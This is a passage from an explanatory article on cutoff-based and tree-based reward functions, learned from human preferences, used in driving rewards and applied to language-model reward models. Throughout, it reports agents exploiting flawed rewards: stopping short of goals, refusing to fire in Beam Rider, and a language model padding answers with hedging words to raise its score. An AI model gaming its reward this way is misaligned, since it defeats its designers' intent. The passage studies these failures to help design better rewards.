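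Putting a minus sign in front of κ makes the same formula steer the search away from the data. Thebelt and colleagues use this version when they can test each choice and refit the trees to the result. The 2022 review *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* also describes both uses. An agent trained on a fixed reward tree gets no such correction, so exploring boxes with little data can reinforce behavior that the tree wrongly rewards.

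Other methods forbid choices far from the data. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) limits the search to the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every data point. If the data form two clusters, the hull includes the empty space between them, so the paper also proposes a separate hull for each cluster.

Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, show that the problem also occurs with neural networks. When they searched for the wine that a neural network rated highest, the result combined high acidity with high pH, although more acid normally means a lower pH. They compared three existing ways of keeping solutions near the data with three new ones on seven test functions. An isolation forest gave the best solutions and took the least time.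 It splits the data at random cutoffs and rejects a point as an outlier if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

An isolation forest consists of trees with axis-aligned splits, so the region it allows is another set of boxes. If the predicted value is higher outside that region, the search may settle at the region's edge.

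## Cutoffs learned from human preferences

People can often tell which of two drives was better without being able to write down a rule for good driving. In preference-based learning, people compare pairs of behaviours, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. When that function is a tree, the algorithm also chooses the cutoffs, and the agent then optimises for them as literally as it would for cutoffs chosen by a designer.

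### From choices to a tree

Bewley and Lecue ask a person to watch two recorded runs side by side and rate which is better on a scale from 0 to 10. A rating at either end counts as 90% confidence that one run is better, because complete certainty would imply an infinite difference in quality.

The algorithm then gives each run a single score. It assumes that

chance of preferring run A to run B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

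where Φ(u) is again the share of the bell curve below u. A 90% preference therefore implies a difference of 1.28. Say a person watches three ten-second drives by the car from the earlier sections and prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each time with 90% confidence. No set of scores fits all these ratings, because going through B puts A 2.56 above C, while the direct comparison puts it only 1.28 above. The algorithm picks the scores with the smallest squared error, which are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C.

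A reward has to apply to single moments, though, and nobody rated those. The algorithm spreads each run's score evenly over its steps, so every second of drive A is worth 0.085. A leaf's value is the average of these shares over all the time that the rated runs spent in it:

leaf value = Σ (steps of run i in the leaf × score of run i / length of run i) / Σ (steps of run i in the leaf)

Suppose A kept a gap of at least two seconds for 8 of its 10 seconds, B for 5 and C for 1. A leaf for long gaps is then worth (8 × 0.085 − 1 × 0.085) / 14, or about 0.043 a second, and a leaf for short gaps is worth −0.037.

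The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm calculates how much a split at each candidate cutoff for each feature would reduce the squared differences between the steps' shares and their leaf's value. It makes the best split and repeats the search until the tree has 100 leaves. The two-second split in the example removes about a third of the error. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best next split without checking which later splits that choice would allow.

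Pruning then undoes the splits one at a time, back to a single leaf. The algorithm keeps the tree that best predicts the original ratings, with a small penalty for each leaf. Bewley and Lecue used the same penalty throughout, although they found the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to it.

Assigning credit in equal shares is crude, but it worked better than fitting the leaf values directly by regression. When Bewley and Lecue tried regression, leaves that only the best or worst runs had entered got extreme rewards, even if a run had spent just one step there.

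### Gaps in the data and shared credit

Ratings can narrow a cutoff only to the range between two neighboring observed values. If the rated drives contain gaps of up to 1.4 seconds and gaps of 2.6 seconds or more, but nothing in between, every cutoff in that range sorts them identically. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm considers only values that occur in the data, so it would require a gap of at least 2.6 seconds. Bewley and colleagues, who later applied the method to aircraft, use the midpoints between observed values, which would give a cutoff of 2.0 seconds.

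The original rule sets a looser cutoff when low values are the good ones. If the good drives through a town stayed below 12 m/s and the bad ones went at 18 m/s or more, the cutoff would be 18 m/s. An agent could then earn the full reward at 17.9 m/s, a speed that nobody has judged.

Dividing a run's score equally among its steps causes a different error. Suppose ten successful runs through a maze each score 1 and last 200 steps, including 40 approaching the food and 100 in the food area. If no unsuccessful run comes near the food, each step in the approach or the food area is worth 1/200. Splitting the two doesn't reduce the error, so the tree keeps them in one leaf, and an agent gains nothing by going on to the food. Researchers call this causal confusion because the reward goes to something that accompanied success instead of what caused it.

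People add to the problem if they judge a run by more than what happened in it. Bewley and Lecue point out that a person may prefer a run for what it nearly achieved or seemed about to do. The algorithm then credits the states the run actually passed through.

### The maze and the lander

Bewley and Lecue's maze is ten units wide, with food in the corner where both coordinates are at least 8. The true reward is 1 for each step in the food area, −1 for each step in lava and 0 elsewhere. For one test, they recorded runs by an agent as it trained on the true reward, then showed pairs of these runs to 62 people, who each rated ten pairs per task.

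The result was much like the example above. Most recorded runs that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, and the tree gave a large positive reward to the entire upper third. The trained agent solved most of the maze but had no incentive to reach the food. A tree fitted to ratings computed from the true reward did better, but its best box still extended too far down, and some runs ended just below the food.

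In another test, one of the two researchers rated runs while the agent was still learning from the tree. The algorithm spread about 600 ratings over the first 100 training episodes, and the reward then stayed fixed. Again the best box was larger than the food area, and the agent sometimes stopped short of the food. Its learned reward quickly became high, but its true performance gradually fell after episode 100.

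A simulated lunar lander failed in a similar way. The tree gave a high reward for a height close to zero, whatever the speed, so the agent kept descending fast and crashed.

Bewley and Lecue then repeated both tests with the same number of ratings, spread over 300 maze episodes and 190 lander episodes. The maze's best box no longer extended beyond the food, and the agent reliably entered it. The lander's new tree rewarded slow vertical movement and penalised descent faster than 0.55 simulator units. The agent slowed down as it approached the ground and landed softly. Both agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

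Later ratings help because once the agent starts to exploit the reward, its own runs supply the missing evidence. If the ten successful maze runs are joined by one in which the agent waits in the approach for 160 steps and gets a score of −1, the approach is worth only (10 × 40 − 160) / 560, or 0.43, times as much per step as the food. Splitting the approach from the food then reduces the error, and the agent gains by going on to the food. This correction doesn't happen if the reward is already fixed when the agent begins to stop short, because nobody rates that run.

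The evidence for this remedy is weak, since each setting had one run and the person giving the ratings had helped design the method. The longer rating period also left less time for performance to fall afterwards. Once its reward was final, the lander trained for 10 episodes, compared with 100 in the first test, and the maze agent trained for 100, compared with 300.

### The car in the corridor

The clearest case of causal confusion comes from a simulated car that had to drive around four obstacles to reach a goal. The goal's position varied, but the car always started at the origin, facing right. The same 62 people also rated runs of this task.

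The tree had sensible rules near the goal, with the highest reward within a distance of 1.16 and a smaller one within 5.84. Further away, it penalised the car for leaving a corridor in which the vertical coordinate y was between −1.64 and 1.68. Staying in this corridor was not part of the task. The algorithm learned the penalty because goals to the right were easier to reach from the car's starting position, so most successful runs drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor.

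Inside the corridor, the tree rewarded the car for facing more than about 124° away from the goal. Many successful runs had first turned away to get round an obstacle, while many failed runs had driven straight at the goal and got stuck against one for many steps. The algorithm shared each run's credit equally among its steps, so facing the goal looked bad. A test of the car's contact sensor could have penalised collisions directly. Bewley and Lecue aren't sure why the algorithm didn't select this test, but suggest that people may not have penalised collisions consistently.

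The trained car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes ignored it. Episodes 950 and 975, near the end of training, were both in the top 10% by learned reward. In episode 950 the car got close to the goal, but in episode 975 it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. By about episode 50, the car had learned to avoid the penalty for leaving the corridor, which limited what it tried afterwards. Its visits to the best leaf peaked around episode 700 and then declined.

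When Bewley and Lecue computed the ratings from the true reward, using the same recorded runs, the car did as well as the agent that produced those runs. So a tree could express a good enough reward for this task. But the computed ratings had another advantage over the human ones, because the algorithm could update the tree after every 60 ratings and choose informative pairs, while the online survey showed people random pairs.

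### Chasing a jet

Bewley and colleagues tested an improved version of the method on three flying tasks with 30 measured features. The tree with 17 leaves described in the first section comes from one of these tasks, in which a jet has 20 steps to chase another. A formula stood in for the human judge:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

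In each comparison, the simulated judge preferred the flight with the higher total reward. The tree recovered the altitude cutoff of 50. The trained agent flew just above this cutoff and dropped below it in 8 of 500 flights (1.6%). The safety-margin formula predicts a narrow margin when flying higher loses reward, as it does when the other jet is low. The behaviour is harmless here because the true reward also jumps at 50. If the judge were a human with only a rough idea of a safe altitude, nobody could tell whether 50 was the right cutoff.

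The leaf for low altitude contains 30 time steps from four flights. The evidence for this cutoff comes from 49 comparisons between one of these flights and a flight that had entered the neighbouring leaf above the cutoff. The simulated judge preferred the flight that had entered the higher leaf every time.

The tree didn't recover the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance cutoff was 43.3, so its distance rules treat an agent trailing at 43 the same as one at 20, although the true reward differs by 23 points a step. The same rules would let the jet fly far too close. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few comparisons to reveal the difference. The ideal distance is also harder to find than the altitude limit, because the true reward only changes slope at a distance of 20 but falls by 100 points at an altitude of 50.

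Another leaf was based on a single time step from the eighth-best of the 200 flights. The jet was then more than 73 units from its target, which deserved no credit, but the leaf was given the flight's high score. An agent that reached this leaf could be highly rewarded for being in a bad position.

Despite these errors, the agent trained on this tree outperformed one trained on the true reward by about 1% of the gap between ideal and random flying. The tree also penalised the jet for falling further behind, which may have made up for the missing distance cutoff. However, Bewley and colleagues chose this tree for analysis because it was the best of ten.

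Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. If all runs have the same length, adding 1 to the reward at every leaf doesn't change which run is preferred. But in the landing task, a flight ends once the jet passes the landing point, so positive rewards would encourage the agent to delay reaching it. Bewley and colleagues therefore made all the rewards in that task negative.

### Trees compared with neural networks

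The table shows how far agents trained on learned rewards fell short of agents trained on the true reward, as a share of the gap between ideal and random flying. Each figure is the median of ten runs, and a negative figure means the agent trained on the learned reward did better.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new split rule | Tree, original split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a jet on a straight path | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
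| Chase an erratic jet | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

The original rule chooses splits that reduce the squared error, while the new rule chooses splits that reduce the number of wrongly predicted preferences. The new rule did better on every task. Bewley and colleagues also regrow the tree from scratch after each flight, because a tree that kept growing got locked into poor early splits.

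Of the three tasks, trees did worst on following, whose true reward is a smooth linear formula. The other two rewards contain jumps, which a tree can copy. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more irregular, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

On the following and landing tasks, trees with the new rule predicted the judge's preferences more accurately than the neural networks did, but agents trained on the trees flew worse. A reward function can therefore predict preferences well and still train an agent poorly.

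Performance with both kinds of reward held up until the simulated judge made mistakes in about 20% of comparisons, and cutting the data to a quarter of the usual amount caused no major drop. But these simulated mistakes are much simpler than real people's misunderstandings. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a later version of the study, gives cost and logistics as the reasons for not asking real pilots.

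### A track limit missing from the tree

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, by Kalra and Brown, replaces the greedy search with gradual adjustment. Each test sends a situation x to the left branch with a certain probability:

chance of going left = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b)))

The algorithm learns the weights w and the offset b, and β controls how sharp the test is. These tests can combine many features, so the regions no longer have to be boxes.

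Kalra and Brown first tried this on CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. The true reward is 1 for each step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, over 200 steps. They collected runs of random behaviour and computed preferences from the true reward. The resulting tree mainly tested the pole's angle and had no clear cutoff for the 2.4-unit limit. In random runs, the pole usually falls long before the cart gets that far, so the data rarely showed that the limit mattered.

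| Start | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the track limit | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

The trees look perfect or nearly so from normal starts, because an agent that keeps the pole upright tends to stay on the track anyway. Only starts near the limit show that the reward doesn't require the agent to stay on the track. The neural network also failed from those starts. Its average of 20.7 comes from a few lucky runs, and the middle half of its runs averaged 8.8. The missing limit is therefore due more to the data than to the tree.

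### Soft and hard outputs

The two tree columns in the table use the same trained tree in different ways. The soft output adds up the rewards of all leaves, each multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The hard output is the reward of the most likely leaf. The hard output has the flat regions and jumps of an ordinary tree, while the soft output turns the jumps into ramps.

Hard outputs didn't reduce agents' performance in CartPole, but they reduced it slightly in mazes made of handwritten digits, where the reward for standing on a digit was its value. With digits from 0 to 9, agents earned 97.3% of the best possible return with soft outputs and 92.9% with hard ones, compared with 97.7% with a neural network.

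Results on two Atari video games were much less consistent. Kalra and Brown first found that some leaves were unreachable. In Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, two of the tree's four leaves were not reached by any game state. They then trained a second version of each tree with a penalty that encouraged equal use of both branches at every test. The table gives the average score of the middle half of the runs, with the average of all runs in brackets.

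| Game | Branch penalty | Soft output | Hard output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | No | 12.8 (20.2) | 16.6 (50.0) | 48.9 (58.3) |
| Breakout | Yes | 29.3 (83.5) | 15.0 (51.5) | same |
| Beam Rider | No | 94.9 (237.2) | 64.1 (189.4) | 254.9 (323.1) |
| Beam Rider | Yes | 30.2 (39.9) | 7.6 (107.6) | same |

Soft outputs did better in three of the four comparisons when averaging only the middle half of the runs, but in only two when averaging all of them. The two averages differ widely because a few very good runs raise the average over all runs. On the middle-half average, which is more stable, no tree came close to the neural network.

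Kalra and Brown suspect that hard outputs give too sparse a signal in these games, which would fit the stalling described earlier. But soft outputs remove much of the tree's appeal, because nobody can trace a reward to one short series of tests when every leaf contributes to it.

The trees also rewarded the wrong things. In Breakout, the tree gave a high reward to screens with many missing bricks, not for hitting a brick with the ball. An agent could in principle keep collecting that reward without hitting any more bricks, as long as it kept the ball in play.

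In the shooting game Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy ship and when the player loses a life. The tree gave a reward of 0 to states in which the player had just hit an enemy, apparently because the two flashes looked alike. Agents trained on the tree's reward moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing, as did agents trained on the neural network's reward.

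### How much the readable tree helped

Kalra and Brown could see the CartPole and Beam Rider errors in the trees before training an agent. With the neural networks, they had to train agents first and watch them fail. Checking the trees first saves time and compute when training runs are large. In CartPole, they also found an error in the tree that a trained agent would not have shown from normal starting states.

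After the car behaved strangely, the tree helped Bewley and Lecue explain why. They could identify the faulty cutoffs and trace them to the car's starting direction. Someone who saw only the driving might have blamed poor learning.

But the researchers who found these errors knew the true rewards. None of these studies tested whether someone without that knowledge would notice the errors. A reader who sees a corridor from −1.64 to 1.68 might at least ask why it's there. The missing track limit in CartPole is harder to notice, because a reader has to think of a rule that isn't in the tree. The lander's first tree had the same kind of fault: it tested height but not speed.

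A tree's size also affects how easy it is to interpret. Kalra and Brown could explain a tree with four leaves test by test, but they found their deeper tree for the digits 0 to 9 hard to interpret. Its tests also combine hundreds of pixels, so a reader has to infer what each one measures from example images. The aircraft trees had about 20 leaves and remained readable because engineers had chosen features with plain meanings, such as altitude and distance.

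### Steps in rewards for language models

A written answer doesn't come with measured features like these, so a tree for language models has to get them from another source. Li (2025) used a dataset in which people had rated answers on five qualities, and fitted decision trees that predict which of two answers a language model will prefer, in order to explain how the models judge.

Some other readable reward models don't use trees. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) breaks a reward model's internal signals into features people can understand and computes the reward from them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) builds the reward from named concepts and asks people only for the most informative concept labels.

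Dividing a language model's reward into steps can also make it harder to exploit. Most reward models give continuous scores, and *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores often differ between equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah won different events at Wimbledon in 2019, so either is a correct answer when a model is asked to name a winner there that year. One popular reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, slightly below a player who won nothing. A language model trained on such scores can learn to raise its score in ways that have nothing to do with quality.

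The remedy is to give similar scores the same reward, which works only if the cutoffs are in the right place. Suppose answers fall into classes of equal quality whose average scores are s apart, and scores within a class spread evenly up to s/2 on either side of its average. If a cutoff lies a distance of d · s from a class's average, with d at most ½, a share ½ − d of the class falls on the far side. The chance that the cutoff separates two equally good answers is then

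2 · (½ − d) · (½ + d) = ½ − 2d²

A cutoff through the middle of a class separates half of all such pairs, while one halfway between two classes, at d = ½, separates none and still distinguishes every better answer from every worse one.

A reward model's real-valued scores don't show where one class of answers ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate these boundaries by scoring each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the model's units. The variation across the four scores shows how uncertain the answer's score is, and the method groups answers whose scores are probably close. All answers in a group earn the same reward, which depends only on the group's rank.

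They tested this on questions with several correct answers. The table shows how often a correct answer clearly outscored a wrong one, and how often two equally good or equally bad answers got nearly the same score.

| Reward model and method | Better answer scores higher | Equal answers score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, raw scores | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V1, one cutoff at the median | 67.6% | 60.4% |
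| Skywork V1, groups | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| GRM, raw scores | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| GRM, one cutoff at the median | 66.5% | 59.4% |
| GRM, groups | 82.6% | 78.5% |

A naive cutoff at the median loses much of the reward model's ability to recognise better answers. Grouping scores loses less, but its loss is larger on a stricter measure, the share of questions on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. With GRM, that share was 83.3% for raw scores and 35.3% after grouping.

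Training results were more favourable. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models that mainly scored answers on following instructions but also gave slightly higher scores for hedging words such as "possibly". When the hedging preference made up 20% of the training data, a language model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and became worse at the task. When trained on grouped scores instead, it hedged less and kept its performance.

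They also trained a language model with four existing reward models and compared raw with grouped scores in 24 settings. Grouping was clearly better in 10 settings and made no significant difference in the other 14. But with only three runs per setting, a sizeable loss could go undetected. In one of those 14, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed. All the experiments used the same eight-billion-parameter language model.

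These results seem to conflict with the transit study by Fang and colleagues, in which a step reward did worse than a graded one. This is probably because the steps in the transit study removed real differences in accuracy, whereas the steps here remove gaps like the one between Djokovic's score and Farah's, which reflects no difference in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues still warn that steps may slow learning, and steps can also produce more of the tied groups described earlier.

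The method forms new groups for each set of answers, whereas the leaves of a tree stay fixed. An answer therefore earns more only by landing in a higher group than the others, and the language model has no fixed cutoff to exploit by producing answers just past it.

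## Cutoffs in driving rewards

Many driving rewards have been published, so these ideas can be checked against real designs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For ten of the papers, they recorded the reward function, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive. Nine of the ten left out some of this information, so Knox and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote them.

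The reward formulas can be used to calculate which way of driving earns the most, but not whether trained cars drive that way. Many papers report only how often the car succeeded. Nearly all the cars in these papers are simulated.

### Charging for braking by the step

*LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car driving through crowds of pedestrians. The car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second the drive takes. To make the ride smooth, it loses another 0.1 on any step in which it accelerates or brakes. The cutoff for this second penalty is at zero acceleration, so the penalty is the same for light braking as for an emergency stop.

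Suppose a car can choose how hard to brake. A hard stop that takes one second incurs the braking penalty 10 times and loses 1.0 points, while a gentle three-second stop loses 3.0. The hard stop also saves another point because the car can brake later and come to rest at the same spot one second earlier. The penalty meant to make the ride smooth therefore favours the rougher stop. A penalty proportional to the deceleration would total the same for both stops, and one proportional to its square would total three times as much for the hard stop.

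However, the car in *LeTS-Drive* can't choose how hard to brake, because its only speed options are to accelerate, decelerate or maintain. To stop gently, it has to alternate between braking and holding its speed. If a stop needs ten braking steps, the total penalty for those steps is 1.0 points whether the car spreads them over one second or three, so only the time penalty still favours the abrupt stop.

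The car searched for the actions with the highest total reward rather than learning from this reward by trial and error. Two neural networks that had learned to imitate an existing planner guided the search. In about 1,000 simulated drives, the car slowed down 18.2 times per drive and took 29.6 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 38.8 times and 43.2 seconds for the imitated planner. Cai and colleagues measure smoothness by the number of decelerations, so their results don't show how abrupt each one was.

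### Two metres of free road

In *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained cars to get through a busy roundabout in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each car had a route to follow and lost 1 point on any step in which its centre was more than 2 metres from that route. Its position within those 2 metres made no difference. Lanes in CARLA are apparently 4 metres wide, so a car could drive with half its body in the next lane without penalty.

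The rest of the reward makes this freedom valuable. On each step of a tenth of a second, the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, minus 0.1. The speed reward peaks at 5 m/s, where the car earns 4.9 points a step, or 9.8 points per metre. The reward counts speed in any direction, and the drive ends at the goal, so a longer path earns more.

By calculation, the car should therefore weave. If it swings 1.5 metres to each side once every 30 metres, it drives about 0.7 metres further than a car going straight and earns about 7 points for the extra distance. The reward also subtracts a steering penalty of half the square of the steering angle in radians, but for an ordinary car this totals only about half a point per swing.

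Chen and colleagues don't report where the cars drove within the lane, so we don't know whether any car wove. Their best algorithm, SAC, reached the goal in 58% of 50 tests with traffic. Nearly all the failures were collisions with the car in front, so lane position was evidently not the main problem. Chen and colleagues blame the collisions on the agent's poor information about other cars' speeds.

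They also tried penalties that grew with the distance from the route or with the square of that distance, and found that the cutoff worked better. They don't say by how much, or how they judged it. The cutoff may have worked better because a car in dense traffic sometimes needs to move aside, and a graded penalty applies to every such move.

*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a later reward for the same simulator, with a speeding term that is −1 whenever the car exceeds 8 m/s and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the same at 8.1 m/s as at 15 m/s, whereas the roundabout reward subtracted another point for each additional metre per second above the limit.

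### Overtaking without returning

Min, Kim and Huh (2019), in *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination*, trained a car to drive on a simulated motorway. According to Knox and colleagues, the car earned 0.5 points for overtaking another vehicle and lost 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. On every step, it also earned a speed reward that rose from 0 at 40 km/h to 1 at 80 km/h.

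Passing a car and staying in the new lane earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points. Passing and then returning earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so these two terms favour not returning. Where the law requires drivers to keep to one side unless they are passing, the reward gives the car an incentive to break that law.

The speed reward gives the car a much stronger incentive to overtake, though. A car stuck behind traffic at 60 km/h earns 0.5 points a step, and one at 80 km/h earns 1, so half a step of faster driving offsets the penalty for a lane change. The speed reward also discourages repeated crossing, in which the car would drop back and pass the same vehicle again. Falling back by 10 metres at 10 km/h below full speed takes 3.6 seconds. At 30 steps a second, the rate that Knox and colleagues assume, the car would lose 27 points of speed reward to gain a bonus of 0.5.

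The project's code repository, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Self Driving Car Control*, describes a stricter charge. There, the car loses 0.5 points and keeps losing them for as long as the lane change lasts. The overtaking bonus can then at best cancel the charge for a single one-step lane change, so only the speed reward makes passing worthwhile. The repository also gives averages for the trained cars:

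| Input | Speed | Vehicles overtaken | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 71.1 km/h | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Laser scanner only | 71.4 km/h | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| Both | 75.0 km/h | 44.8 | 19.4 |

The car with both inputs made 19.4 lane changes. It would have needed about 90 if it had left its lane and returned for every pass. This fits the prediction that cars don't return, but doesn't prove it, because a car can also pass several vehicles before moving back, or overtake one that was already in another lane.

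A designer who wants the car to return to its lane has to make that part of the task. In the overtaking task in *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), which also uses CARLA, the car has to pass a slower vehicle and return to its original lane before crossing a finish line. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reward functions that divide overtaking into leaving the lane, passing and returning, with a separate reward for each phase.

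### Keeping a racing car off the guard rail

The most direct comparison of flat and graded rewards for road position comes from a rally game. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) started from an earlier reward that depended only on the car's speed v and the angle α between the car and the road. Cars trained on it slid along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so a car sliding along it still points in the right direction.

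They tried three ways to include the car's distance d from the middle of a road of width w:

- centre distance: R = v(cos α − d)
- dead band: R = v(cos α − max(d − 0.5w, 0))
- sigmoid: R = v(cos α − 1 / (1 + e^(−4(|d| − 0.5w))))

The dead band is flat across the whole road and has a kink at each edge. The sigmoid replaces each kink with a smooth curve. The table shows the reward divided by the car's speed for a car pointing straight along a 6-metre-wide road, assuming that distances are in metres.

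| Distance from centre | Angle and speed only | Centre distance | Dead band | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 m | 1 | −1.1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 m (road edge) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 m | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.02 |

A car 1.8 metres wide touches a rail at the road's edge when its centre is 2.1 metres from the middle of the road. At that distance, the dead band hasn't reduced the reward, and the sigmoid has reduced it by only 3%. With the centre-distance reward, the car loses points in proportion to its speed once it is more than a metre from the middle.

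In training on a single track, cars with the original reward hit something 9.2 times per kilometre at an average of 106.3 km/h. With the centre-distance reward, they had 2.3 hits per kilometre at 91.4 km/h. All three new rewards greatly reduced hits, but the dead band did worst. Jaritz and colleagues suggest that its flat part makes it less suitable for learning by small improvements. They give no separate figures for the dead band or the sigmoid.

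The centre-distance reward has a fault too, because it penalises the fastest line through a bend, which cuts to the inside. The trained cars didn't take that line. Jaritz and colleagues say this is because the network can't anticipate the road ahead and the car always tries to stay in the middle. A dead band would let the car use the whole road. Its designer has to decide whether this freedom is worth the weaker warning near the edge.

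Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, ran a similar comparison in a simulator for one-tenth-scale cars. Their centre-distance reward was v · cos α − d, with speed and distance rescaled. Under this reward, a car that stops far from the middle keeps losing points until it moves back. It would lose nothing under the rally reward, because speed multiplies that whole formula.

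They compared this with a reward for progress along the track and a reward for choosing the same speed and steering as a conventional racing planner. All agents also earned 1 point for finishing a lap and lost 1 for crashing. By the end of training, agents with the progress reward got about 50% of the way round on average and those with the centre-distance reward about 70%, so rewarding position helped again. Agents rewarded for copying the planner did better still, getting about 90% of the way within 15,000 of the 50,000 training steps.

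AWS DeepRacer, Amazon's teaching platform for small self-driving race cars, has a beginner's reward with cutoffs instead of a slope. Its sample code sets the reward by how far the car is from the centre line:

| Distance from centre, as a share of track width | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1 |
| Up to 25% | 0.5 |
| Up to 50% | 0.1 |
| Beyond 50% | 0.001 |

The reward is therefore constant across the middle fifth of the track, and a car can zigzag there without losing any. The reward also doesn't depend on speed. Without discounting, a car that stays in the middle band earns twice as much from a 30-second lap as from a 15-second lap. Another of Amazon's sample reward functions is meant to prevent zigzagging, but it also uses a cutoff. It reduces the reward by 20% whenever the steering angle exceeds 15°, so a car can still weave at 14° without a penalty.

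### When crashing earns more than staying parked

A collision penalty is usually a single number, and whether it is large enough depends on the other rewards the car can earn. Knox and colleagues test whether a penalty is large enough by calculating the return of three drives: one in which the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination, one in which it stays parked until time runs out, and one in which it arrives safely. Presumably everyone would rank the crash below staying parked.

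They could do the calculation for nine of their ten papers. In seven of the nine, the crash earned more than staying parked. These six examples include the two rewards that passed:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (Chen and colleagues) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
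| Town driving, the CARLA simulator's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, a reward called CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |

The first figure in the table differs from the −515.71 printed by Knox and colleagues because theirs is a misprint. Their formula gives −2,342, which agrees with the rest of their calculation.

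CIRL shows how a penalty can look large and still be too small. The car loses 100 points if it hits another vehicle, but every tenth of a second it gains points equal to its speed in km/h. At 60 km/h, it makes up the loss in less than two-tenths of a second. In the original CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues report it, the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points and each metre of progress adds 1, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress is enough to offset the damage.

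A car may still drive carefully under a reward that fails this test, because a crash ends the drive and the car loses everything it could still have earned. In the roundabout, a car that crashes with 100 metres to go loses about 980 points of future reward on top of the 10-point penalty. With 1 metre to go, it loses only about 10 points on top of the penalty. The incentive to avoid a crash is therefore strong at the start of the route and weak near the end, which designers are unlikely to have intended.

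The incentive can also reverse if the car is stuck. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car blocked by a fixed obstacle. Like the delivery robot that lost points for waiting, it may do better to crash. In the roundabout reward, the car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 10 points for a collision. By this arithmetic, a permanently blocked car with more than 10 seconds left would score higher by crashing.

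LeTS-Drive penalizes a collision by 1000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in m/s. The penalty is 25,500 points at 5 m/s and about 500 at almost no speed. The car loses 1 point for each second it waits, so a blocked car would gain by creeping into a pedestrian only if the expected wait were more than 500 seconds, and the drives lasted at most 120 seconds.

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the single fixed collision penalty used in many papers is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They favour penalties that depend on speed and on what the car hits.

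### How much risk a reward accepts

The two rewards that passed the parking test may still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the chance of arriving safely at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is that chance, then

return when parked = p · (return on arrival) + (1 − p) · (return after a crash)

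Solving for the accepted risk of a crash gives

1 − p = (arrival − parked) / (arrival − crash)

The top of this fraction is what the car gains by making the trip, and the bottom is what it loses by crashing instead of arriving. Doubling the collision penalty therefore roughly halves the accepted risk. For the intersection, raising the penalty from 10 to 20 points would lower the accepted risk from 16.5% (1.8/10.9) to 8.6%. For LeTS-Drive, the accepted risk is 3.8%.

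To compare tasks of different lengths, Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

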